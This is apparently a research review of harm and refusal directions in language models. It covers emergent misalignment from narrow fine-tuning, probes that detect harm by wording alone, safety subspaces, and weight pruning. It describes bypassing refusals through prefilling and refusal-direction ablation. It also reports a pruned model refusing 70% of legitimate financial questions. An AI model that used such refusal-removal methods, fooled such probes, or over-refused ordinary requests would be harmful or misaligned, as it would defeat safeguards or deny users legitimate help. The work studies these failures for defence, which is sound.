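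In 2025 Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted an activation direction from several such models by subtracting one mean activation from another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results, reporting that models trained on different datasets gave very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Soligo's group described this as a convergent representation of misalignment. If the errors in the estimates are independent, a cosine of 0.8 between two directions means that each has a cosine of about 0.89 with their common component, which is too high to be explained by chance.

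The agreement of 0.90 that Nadaf found supports the same conclusion. Agreement was between 0.84 and 0.94 at every layer measured. Behaviour partly agreed too. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice had a similar but weaker effect on answers to financial questions.

However, Nadaf's three models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice. In all three datasets, someone asks for advice in ordinary prose and gets a confident bad answer. Because the datasets share this format, we would expect high agreement between the estimates whether the shared component is misalignment or bad advice in a chat.

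### What happens when the format changes

Li and colleagues tested this by including datasets with a different format. One was insecure code, in which the user gives an unfinished program and the model completes it. They made others by rewriting datasets as code while keeping the content. For example, in a dataset of unpopular tastes, the user asks about music and the assistant confesses a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user requests a function called preferred_music_style(), which returns the same sentence.

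They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these datasets, extracted a misalignment direction from each resulting model and compared the directions at every layer.

| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
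| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The first row roughly reproduces the convergence result. The second row shows no agreement between two datasets that both cause emergent misalignment. The Qwen rows are the most informative, because the direction for medical advice agrees better with the direction for a fondness for recorder solos (0.80) than with the direction for the same medical advice written as code (0.46). At least in that model, changing the format moved the direction more than changing the content did.

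An ablation in Olmo supports the same conclusion. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction at layer 32 cut that rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. A developer who relied on the convergence claim and reused a direction from code would have made this model misaligned much more often.

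The comparison has only those three conditions. A random direction would have been a useful fourth, because removing an arbitrary direction might also raise a rate as low as 4.48%. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a case where this control mattered. Misalignment directions transferred between four model families reduced unwanted code in the answers by 13 to 46 points, but random and perpendicular directions did about as well.

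Noise may well have lowered the cosines in the table, but it probably isn't the main reason they are low. The insecure-code direction may be a poor estimate, because training data in code form tends to produce less misalignment. If two noisy estimates have split-half cosines of r₁ and r₂, and the true cosine between their directions is x, their measured cosine should be about x√(r₁r₂). For noise to shrink a true cosine of 0.8 to about 0.04, √(r₁r₂) would have to be 0.05. If the medical direction has a split-half cosine of 0.8, the insecure-code direction would need one of about 0.003, which would make it almost pure noise. That is unlikely, because its cosine with the financial-advice direction is 0.18 and is positive at every layer.

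Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that fine-tuning affects prompts more when they resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured each test prompt's distance from the centre of the training data in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. By this measure, the three advice datasets are close together and insecure code is far from them.

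For the advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer and may explain part of the correlation. Nearness and open-endedness were not strongly linked for insecure code, so open-endedness can't fully explain the correlation. Li and colleagues also sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and averaged within each group before correlating, which usually gives a stronger correlation than using individual prompts.

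Behaviour also depended on the format. When Li and colleagues changed the format but not the content, the share of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a compatible pattern with a different method. Fine-tuning shifted the activations of training and test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts were more similar where the two kinds of prompt overlapped before training, at least when measured at the last token of the prompt.

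### Reading the two sets of results together

Soligo's group found high agreement between datasets in similar formats. Li and colleagues found the same, but the agreement disappeared when the format changed. These results are consistent with each other and support a direction that repeats across topics within one format, rather than a single direction for emergent misalignment in general.

These results don't rule out a shared component. The cosine of 0.46 between the medical advice estimate and its code version is more than 30 times the chance level for vectors of about 5,000 entries. If the two estimates are equally good and share only a part that doesn't depend on format, each has a cosine of √0.46, or 0.68, with that part. Some of that part is bound to reflect medicine, because both versions are about medicine. The near-zero cosine between medical advice and insecure code, which differ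 in both topic and format, suggests that the part specific to misalignment is small.

The 0.80 agreement for unpopular tastes may reflect only the chat format, since liking bad recorder music isn't harmful. But this dataset can also cause emergent misalignment, so the shared component could be real misalignment produced by chat-style data. Telling the two apart requires a model fine-tuned on ordinary, good advice in the same format. If its direction also agreed at 0.8, format would be the better explanation.

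For now, a developer can reasonably estimate a direction on medical advice and try it on financial advice, but should estimate it again before applying it to coding data. These cosines all compare activation directions. It is not known whether harmful task vectors in weight space depend as heavily on format, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to depend on it less, since the training loss includes every token of the format.

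### Harmfulness probes that rely on wording

Directions that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones have the same weakness. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, and a linear probe amounts to an activation direction plus a threshold. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activations in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones.

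On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were at least 98% accurate. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two unseen datasets of harmful requests, they detected between 0% and 43%. They still classified most harmless prompts from an unseen dataset correctly, so most errors were harmful requests classified as harmless. A split-half test would not have revealed this failure, because both halves would have come from the original datasets.

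Wang and colleagues also examined what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original sets, so the task did not require understanding harm. They then had GPT-4o replace each prompt's harmful content while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy on AdvBench fell from 99.5% to 20.6%. The rewritten prompts were all harmless, so the probe flagged about four in five harmless requests as malicious.

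When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts so that they no longer followed the pattern of the harmful ones, accuracy recovered to 96.0%. Single words also had an effect, with a false positive rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions that used alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't help, which suggests that the problem was in the training data. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models themselves answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on the four collections tested. A direction computed as the difference between mean activations on the same two sets would presumably have picked up the same shortcuts.

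The results show that wording was enough to trigger the probes. They don't show whether the probes had also learned something about harm that doesn't depend on wording, because the experiment included rephrasings of only the harmless, cleaned prompts. Rephrasing the harmful prompts as well would test this.

Training probes on more varied data seems to help them work on new datasets. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 benchmarks, training probes on many datasets at once and testing each probe on a dataset left out of its training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. In a related test, they held out one source of malicious prompts at a time. The AUC was 0.93 for a Llama model and 0.96 for a Qwen model, but only 0.74 for a Gemma model.

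These numbers measure something different from those of Wang and colleagues, which look far worse. AUC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, regardless of its threshold. A probe with a high AUC can still miss most of the harmful prompts if its threshold is in the wrong place for the new data, so a monitor needs both good ranking and a suitable threshold.

David and Fomin also added a short instruction after each prompt telling the model to classify it, which raised the AUC on Gemma from 0.74 to 0.93. Much of the improvement came from the format of the instruction, since asking for the labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin rightly don't claim that their probe measures harmfulness itself.

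### Checks that follow from these failures

A useful check changes a feature that could be mistaken for harm while keeping the harm the same, or removes the harm while keeping everything else the same.

The developer rewrites the harmful examples in new wording and in a different layout, then estimates the direction again. Dividing the cosine between estimates from different formats by the cosine between estimates from the same format gives an upper limit on how much of the vector can be harm. The direction should also predict changes in behaviour caused by wording alone. Li and colleagues wrote 100 paraphrases of eight questions and checked whether projections onto the misalignment direction predicted which versions drew worse answers. The correlations were only 0.24, 0.21 and 0.15 in three models, compared with 0.42, 0.33 and 0.33 for a direction fitted specifically to predict harmful answers.

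For an insecure-code run, the harmless control with matching format is a run on secure code with the same settings. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* includes this control and reports 99.6% separability for the insecure-code adapter and 50.0% for the secure-code adapter, which is chance level for two equal classes. This is decent evidence that code format alone didn't create the direction found in the insecure-code run.

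A stricter version keeps the code identical and changes only its stated purpose. Nadaf made this comparison in weight space and found that a first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% harder than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. The difference was consistent enough to be real, but without the matched run, the estimate would have consisted mostly of the roughly 93% of the push that both steps share.

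**Held-out kinds of harm.** If the examples cover fraud, weapons and harassment, the developer leaves out one category, estimates the direction from the other two and tests it on the one left out. The developer should report results for each category, because an average can hide a failure. In the study by David and Fomin, one neutral instruction seemed to have almost no effect on average, but it improved detection on two datasets and cut the AUC on a third from 83 to 63 points.

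The type of task should vary along with the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further between subject areas on tasks the model had already learned well. A held-out test on an easy task could therefore overstate how well the estimate repeats on harder ones.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs for each combination of model and dataset, differing only in the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. If two directions each come from a single run and one appears to lower harm by 0.05 more than the other, the difference may be due to chance.

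Running every combination of two datasets, two formats and two seeds gives eight runs and 28 pairwise cosines. Four pairs differ only in seed, four only in format and four only in dataset. If the cosines average 0.7 for the seed pairs and 0.3 for the format pairs, at most about 43% (0.3/0.7) of the squared length of the part that repeats across seeds also repeats across formats. The cosine between that part and its component shared across formats is therefore at most about 0.65. With LoRA, all eight runs should start from the same A matrix, or the seed pairs' cosines will be too low to serve as a reference.

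## Testing whether the direction is specific to harm

A direction can recur across prompts and datasets and still have little to do with harm. Any training may have large effects along some directions in weight space. Training along such a direction would strengthen whatever the data taught, whether that was harmful behavior or mathematics. Subtracting the direction would therefore remove some mathematical ability as well as some harmfulness, and a monitor tracking it would flag ordinary, useful training runs.

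### Projecting harmful and useful training onto a safety subspace

Several published defences assume that safety training changes the weights within a subspace that is largely specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

For each model, the researchers subtracted the base weights from the weights of the released, aligned version. The resulting alignment update also includes the effects of instruction-following and everything else the developers trained. To get an update more specific to safety, the researchers fine-tuned base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, and subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned weights.

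They then applied a singular value decomposition to each matrix of the update. It writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one updates, from the largest to the smallest:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a write part and each v is a read part, in the sense introduced earlier. The singular value σ gives the size of the term, and the squares of the σ's add up to the squared length of the matrix. The first k vectors u span the candidate safety subspace, and P_k = U_kU_kᵀ projects onto it, where U_k is the matrix with those k vectors as its columns. The u's are the left singular vectors, which the paper's formulas use, although its text at one point calls them the right singular vectors.

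Next they fine-tuned the aligned models on either 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails or 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA. They then either kept only the part of the resulting update Δ_T inside the subspace, giving the weights W + P_kΔ_T, or removed that part, giving W + (I − P_k)Δ_T. If the subspace were specific to safety, keeping only the part inside it should preserve most of the harmful behaviour learned from BeaverTails but little of the maths ability learned from MetaMathQA.

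Two controls replaced the subspace and left the fine-tuning update unchanged. One used k singular vectors chosen at random from the same safety update instead of the top k. The other used vectors from a random matrix. Both suit this question better than the random-vector control in the toxicity experiments, because the edit still comes from real training and only the part that the developer keeps is different.

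### Energy kept and subspace overlap

Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much of an update lies in the subspace with the energy-kept ratio:

E_k = ‖P_kΔ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose a layer has three outputs and two inputs, the safety subspace consists of the first output alone, and the fine-tuning update has the rows (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The squared entries add up to 10. The projection keeps only the first row, which contributes 5, so E_k is 0.5. A random one-dimensional subspace would keep a third of the total on average, so this update overlaps with the safety direction moderately more than expected by chance.

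Their other measure compares the leading directions of two updates. They take enough left singular vectors from each to cover a chosen share of its squared length, which gives k₁ and k₂ vectors, and put them in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. Then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 1 when one subspace contains the other and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. In the toy layer, suppose the harmful update's two leading directions are outputs 1 and 2, and the useful update's are outputs 1 and 3. They share one direction out of two, so the overlap is 0.5. This is less than the 2/3 expected for two random planes, because the layer has only three outputs. In a layer with 3,000 outputs, the expected overlap would be below 0.001, so an overlap of 0.5 would be far above chance.

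Neither measure uses the sign of an update. Δ and −Δ have the same left singular vectors, so a run that removes safety and a run that restores it can have an overlap of 1. The measures also don't use the read parts, so they don't distinguish between two updates that write to the same outputs in response to different inputs.

### The leading directions make both kinds of training stronger

The energy-kept ratio was not specific to harm. It rose linearly with k by about the same amount for harmful and useful updates, and it was about as high for the two random controls as for the safety subspace.

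The behaviour of the edited models did depend on the subspace. The table shows results with k at half its maximum. "Maths" is the share of correct answers on the GSM8K test. "Harm" is GPT-4o-mini's average score for answers to AdvBench's harmful requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5. "Random" is the control that draws singular vectors from the same alignment update.

| Model | Maths, aligned → fine-tuned | Maths, leading half | Maths, random half | Harm, aligned → fine-tuned | Harm, leading half | Harm, random half |
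|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

In all ten comparisons, the leading half preserved more of the harm from harmful training, and more of the maths skill from maths training, than the random half, which had about the same energy. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to the leading directions of an alignment update, and that these directions don't encode safety.

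They describe the boost as equal for the two behaviours, but the results don't quite show that. As a share of the full effect of fine-tuning, averaged over the models, the leading half kept 54% of the harm gain against 32% for the random half, and 47% of the maths gain against 33%. This hints at a larger boost for harm. But maths training raised Qwen 7B's accuracy by only 0.07, so a difference of 0.01, about the sampling error, changes its maths share by 14 percentage points. The safe reading is that these directions carry a great deal besides harm.

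In the two smaller Qwen models, Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanations that the projections had damaged the models in general or made them refuse everything. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, stayed within about a point across all the projections, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model did not reveal a layer where safety could be separated from learning.

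The purer safety update gave the same pattern, but it was a weak test. Safety tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the released aligned version. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the score only to 3.84, which left little room for one subspace to outperform another. A further run on the 1B Llama model gave the same result with a different safety-training method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

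### When a fifth of the data is harmful

Developers rarely receive a purely harmful dataset, so Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 20% harmful answers and 80% maths problems. They then tested whether projection could remove the harmful behaviour without losing the maths ability.

The paper's text describes removing the safety subspace, but the captions of the result tables describe keeping it. The results fit the captions, since the models behave almost like the untouched ones with k at 1% and come close to the fine-tuned ones with k at 99%. Reading each row from right to left therefore shows the effect of discarding more of the update.

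| Llama 2 7B, mixed data | Maths | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full update | 0.30 | 3.08 |
| Leading 75% kept | 0.27 | 2.38 |
| Leading 50% kept | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| Leading 25% kept | 0.23 | 1.91 |
| No update | 0.20 | 1.74 |

Harm and maths fall together, though not at exactly the same rate. The leading half keeps 50% of the maths gain and only 31% of the added harm. The subspace doesn't explain this difference, because a half taken from a random matrix gave the same two scores, 0.25 and 2.15. In Qwen 7B the pattern was reversed, with the leading half keeping about 14% of the maths gain and 45% of the added harm.

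A useful baseline would have been to multiply the whole update by a number below 1. Discarding directions at random makes an update smaller, and the model learns less of everything from a smaller update. If scaling gives the same trade-off between harm and maths performance, the developer has no reason to compute a subspace.

### Which updates overlap most

The experiments so far cover only subspaces from safety training. To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the leading directions of the alignment, harmful and useful updates in pairs. If there is a shared safety subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because both affect safety, though in opposite ways.

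All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would, but in the aligned models the harmful and useful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair at any layer of any model. The above-random overlap is consistent with the energy-kept ratio looking random, because overlap compares only the leading directions, while the ratio counts the whole update, including its many small terms.

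The harmful and useful runs may resemble each other partly because they started from the same aligned weights and used the same optimiser and learning rate, whereas the alignment update came from the developers' own, much longer training. That part of the resemblance would be unrelated to safety.

In the safety-tuned models, the useful update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful update did. This result is harder to explain because both runs started from the same safety-tuned weights. The useful run had five times as many examples, so its leading directions may have been better defined. Comparing runs with equal numbers of examples would show whether this explains the difference.

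Ponkshe and colleagues made a similar comparison for activations, using 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. They take this as evidence against a separate safety region in activation space, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because two groups of points can fill the same plane and still sit on opposite sides of a line. Their overlap would then be 1, yet a linear probe would separate them perfectly. Wang and colleagues' probes came close to perfect separation within their own datasets.

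Ponkshe and colleagues also accept that steering along an activation direction can switch refusal on and off in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace holds only safety, so that a developer could edit it without losing what the model learned from fine-tuning.

### Harmless training that helps a harmful task

Gradients can be used to measure the shared part at each step of training. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The model's loss on harmful answers also fell during training, so harmful answers became more likely even though the data contained none.

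To find out why, they defined a contrast between safe and harmful answers to the same harmful requests:

c(w) = L_safe(w) − L_harmful(w)

L_safe and L_harmful are the losses on the safe and harmful answers. Raising c makes the harmful answers more likely relative to the safe ones, so the gradient ∇c is a harm direction. It is the one-step version of the paired difference described earlier, and it also cancels the topic of the request. The useful direction is the negative gradient of the loss on Alpaca.

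The cosine between the two directions was above 0.3, far above chance, across many layers and stages of training. A cosine of 0.3 means that a short step along the useful direction raises c by 30% as much as a step of the same length along the harm direction.

However, the safe answers are mostly refusals or warnings, and Alpaca trains a model to answer what it is asked, so both directions push the model towards answering. They may have this in common rather than harm. The gradient on a matched set of harmless requests, contrasting helpful answers with refusals, would show how much of the 0.3 comes from this shared push.

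The value also may not be typical. Nadaf measured a cosine for harmless chat that was more than ten times smaller, although that work studied a different kind of harm and used a different estimation procedure.

When the harm direction and the useful direction have a cosine of 0.3, a developer can project the harm direction out of a single small gradient step and still make 1 − 0.3² = 91% as much progress on the useful task. At a cosine of 0.6, that falls to 64%.

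Wu and colleagues' defence gives some indirect support. It re-estimates the safety signal during training and perturbs the model's activations so that the weight updates avoid harm. Averaged over three models, the harmful score was 32.5% before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% with the defence, while task performance remained competitive. This shows that training can keep much of the useful learning without the added harm. The method never subtracts a weight direction, so the result doesn't show whether subtracting a stored one would do the same.

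### Pruning individual weights

A pruning study from April 2026 reached a more hopeful conclusion about separating harm from useful ability. Pruning means setting selected weights to zero. The researchers worked mainly with aligned, chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B, and Qwen 2.5 32B.

The researchers chose which weights to prune using a gradient-based score. If a weight w has gradient g on the loss for harmful answers, setting it to zero changes that loss by about −wg. A large positive value means that harmful answers become less likely without the weight. Because the score keeps its sign, it separates weights that make harmful answers more likely from weights that make them less likely. The researchers also scored every weight on ordinary data and pruned those that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones.

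The models were attacked before harm was measured, because refusals could hide the effect. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. A stronger attack also removes the weights behind refusal. The StrongREJECT classifier scored the answers from 0 (a refusal or harmless answer) to 1. The table gives the largest reductions in this score for which accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell by at most 0.05.

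| Model | Harm under prefilling | Reduction | Harm with refusal also removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 92.2% | 0.79 | 82.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.17 | 96.3% | 0.64 | 95.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.21 | 94.0% | 0.66 | 90.8% |

These results come from the best settings in a sweep, scored on the same prompts the researchers used to choose them, so they are somewhat optimistic. But the controls are good. Pruning random weights, with the same number in each part of the model and the same spread of magnitudes, changed neither harm nor utility. Pruning the weights ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harm less, especially in the Qwen models under the stronger attack.

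The most useful control for specificity applied the same method to factual knowledge. Pruning the weights behind TriviaQA answers lowered factual accuracy and harmful generation at roughly the same rate. The method therefore doesn't isolate every ability it is applied to, which makes its success in isolating harmful generation more informative.

The weights chosen for different kinds of harm also partly overlapped. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights that share 20 have an index of 20/180, or 0.11. In all three models, the sets for different harm categories overlapped more with each other than with the set for TriviaQA. Pruning the weights chosen for one category also reduced harmful answers in others.

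Those shared weights don't cover everything that "harm" may mean, since pruning them only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. Pruning weights chosen from bad medical, financial or sports advice worked much better, and weights chosen from one of these topics often worked for the others too, although these datasets again share a chat format.

### A side effect the benchmarks missed

TriviaQA accuracy is a narrow measure of the damage pruning does. When the researchers asked the pruned Llama model for legitimate financial advice, it refused 70.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% before pruning. The share of full answers fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The pruned Qwen models still answered about 90% of these questions, but the 14B model opened 73.0% of its replies with an apology.

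The pruned Llama model also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Its weights for harmful answers were therefore not specific to harm in the way that matters to users. They could be separated from the weights for trivia, but not from those for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The maths test in the subspace experiments has the same weakness, because maths problems look nothing like harmful requests. Removing a direction could leave maths performance unchanged and still impair the model's answers to legitimate questions about medicine, security or money.

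### Do the findings conflict?

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no linear subspace isolates safety, but the pruning results show that removing a particular set of weights mostly affects harmful answers. Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the singular value decomposition selects.

Suppose useful training changes every entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix by +1 or −1 at random, and harmful training adds 10 to each of 100 entries, no two of which share a row or column. The harmful part has a squared length of 100 × 10² = 10,000, about 1% of the update's total. Its nonzero singular values are all 10, while the largest singular value of the random part is about 2√1,000, or 63. The leading directions of the combined update would therefore come almost entirely from useful training. But a developer who knew the 100 positions could undo the harm by editing only those entries, which are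 0.01% of the weights.

Real useful updates have even larger leading terms than random ones. A behaviour that depends on a few scattered weights can therefore barely show up in an update's leading directions, even if it is easy to isolate weight by weight.

Pruning also moves a model along a direction in weight space, because it adds a vector whose entry is −w for each pruned weight w and 0 for every other weight. The opposite of that vector is a candidate harm direction, and in these three models it is fairly specific to harm by the TriviaQA measure. So the subspace results show that the largest terms of alignment, safety and fine-tuning updates don't supply a specific harm direction, not that none exists.

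However, the vector comes from a gradient score on the current weights, so it describes weights the model already uses. Harmful fine-tuning might change other weights more. A monitor that checked only the pruned positions could miss fine-tuning that produced the harmful behaviour through other weights.

The two studies also tested different sets of models. In the pruning study, harm and utility were inseparable in the 1.5B version of Qwen 2.5, separable with a considerable loss of utility in the 7B version, and most separable at 14B and 32B. Ponkshe and colleagues tested nothing larger than 7B, and the two studies agree on the smallest Qwen model.

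Alignment training also affects how specific pruning is to harm. Pruning that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 0.05 cut harm under prefilling by 47.5% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 92.2% in the aligned version. In OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, pruning with refusal removed cut harm by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after preference training, with accuracy losses of up to 0.10. A result about specificity at one stage may therefore not hold at the next.

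Finally, the experiments measure different kinds of harm. The subspace experiments measure a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning, while the pruning experiments measure whether a model can still produce harmful answers once an attacker has bypassed its refusals. One of these could be separable from useful ability even if the other is not.

Running both methods on the same models would answer most of the remaining questions. A researcher could take the harmful update from a 14B model, keep only the positions that the pruning score selects, and compare the result with an equally large part of the update taken from its leading singular directions.

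### A minimum test of specificity

To test whether a candidate direction is specific to harm, a developer can compare it with two other vectors. One comes from fine-tuning the same starting model on a useful task, with the same answer format, number of examples and optimiser settings. The other is random. The developer rescales all three vectors so that their parts in each weight matrix have the same length, then subtracts each one from the same model at several strengths and measures harm and utility each time.

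Suppose subtracting the harm vector lowers the attack success rate by 20 points and subtracting the random vector lowers it by 1. That rules out damage from the size of the edit as the cause of the drop. If subtracting the useful-task vector lowers the rate by 18 points, nearly all of the effect comes from something the two training runs share, and the direction isn't specific to harm. If it lowers the rate by 3 points, most of the effect comes from the harmful data.

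Utility scores can change this conclusion. If subtracting a harm vector lowers harm by 20 points but also lowers maths accuracy by 15 points, the vector is a poor target for subtraction, even if subtracting the useful-task vector removes no harm. Each vector needs its own coefficient, so the developer should compare how much harm each one removes at the same loss of utility. Shrinking the whole of a harmful or mixed fine-tuning update gives another baseline for any method that keeps or discards part of it.

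The utility tests should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about legal investments or safe doses of a medicine. The harm tests should include a condition that bypasses refusal, so that a rise in refusals isn't mistaken for a loss of ability.

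## Deciding whether one direction is enough

Even if a harm direction is specific to harm and appears across datasets, the model may be able to produce the same harm along other directions. A developer therefore has to decide how many directions to subtract, protect or monitor. Most of the evidence comes from activations and concerns refusal, where the case for a single direction is strongest.

### The case for one refusal direction

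In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at every layer l and at every token position i in the template text that follows the instruction. Then they computed

r = μ − ν

where μ is the mean activation on harmful instructions and ν the mean on harmless ones. This gives one candidate vector for each layer and position. Using 32 more instructions of each kind, they chose the candidate that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, with little change to other behaviour.

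Ablation projects r out of the activations at every layer and token, so the model can't represent anything along that direction. Addition replaces each activation x with x + r at every token, but only at the layer r came from.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction removed most of these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for three health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They also called their work an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

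This result concerns refusal rather than harmful capability, because ablation adds no new capability to the model. Harm may need more directions than refusal does. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

### Sufficient and exhaustive directions

A direction can be sufficient without being exhaustive. It is sufficient if changing it alone changes the behaviour. It is exhaustive if it contains everything that supports the behaviour, so removing it eliminates the behaviour.

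Suppose harmful fine-tuning gives a model two routes to a harmful answer. Route A is a weaker tendency to refuse, and route B is a habit of going along with fictional scenarios. Route A works on 80% of harmful requests and route B on 50%. The two are independent, and the model gives a harmful answer if either works.

| Routes open | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| A only | 80% |
| B only | 50% |
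| A and B | 90% |

Adding direction A to the original model raises harmful answers from 0% to 80%, so A is enough to cause them. Removing A from the fine-tuned model lowers them only from 90% to 50%, so A doesn't account for all of them. Removing direction B alone lowers them from 90% to 80%, so a developer who tests directions one at a time might discard B. But removing B after A lowers them from 50% to 0%.

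If none of the test prompts involved fiction, B would never succeed, and A would look exhaustive. So a claim that a direction is exhaustive holds only for the kinds of request that were tested.

Arditi and colleagues' results may include a case where one direction isn't enough. After they removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. Something other than the refusal direction apparently still contributes to refusal in Llama-2 when the system prompt is present, although further tests suggested that the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the gap between the model families.

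Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) report a clearer case in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks in sequence, mixing in 500 safety examples, most of them harmful requests paired with refusals. They then estimated the resulting model's refusal direction and ablated it while the model answered 60 new harmful prompts. Most of the refusals survived, so the model no longer relied mainly on that direction. However, they used the same layer and token position throughout, and ablating a direction from another layer might have removed more refusals.

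### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting means. Their loss has three terms:

L = λ₁L_ablate + λ₂L_add + λ₃L_retain

L_ablate is low when the model answers harmful requests with the direction removed, and L_add is low when the model refuses harmless requests with the direction added. L_retain penalises changes to harmless answers when the direction is removed. The λ's set the relative importance of the three terms.

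They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Each region is a cone, which contains every combination a₁b₁ + … + a_Nb_N of perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N with no negative coefficients. A cone is smaller than the full subspace because it excludes the opposite directions, which would weaken refusal. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it, ablated each one separately and measured the attack success rate.

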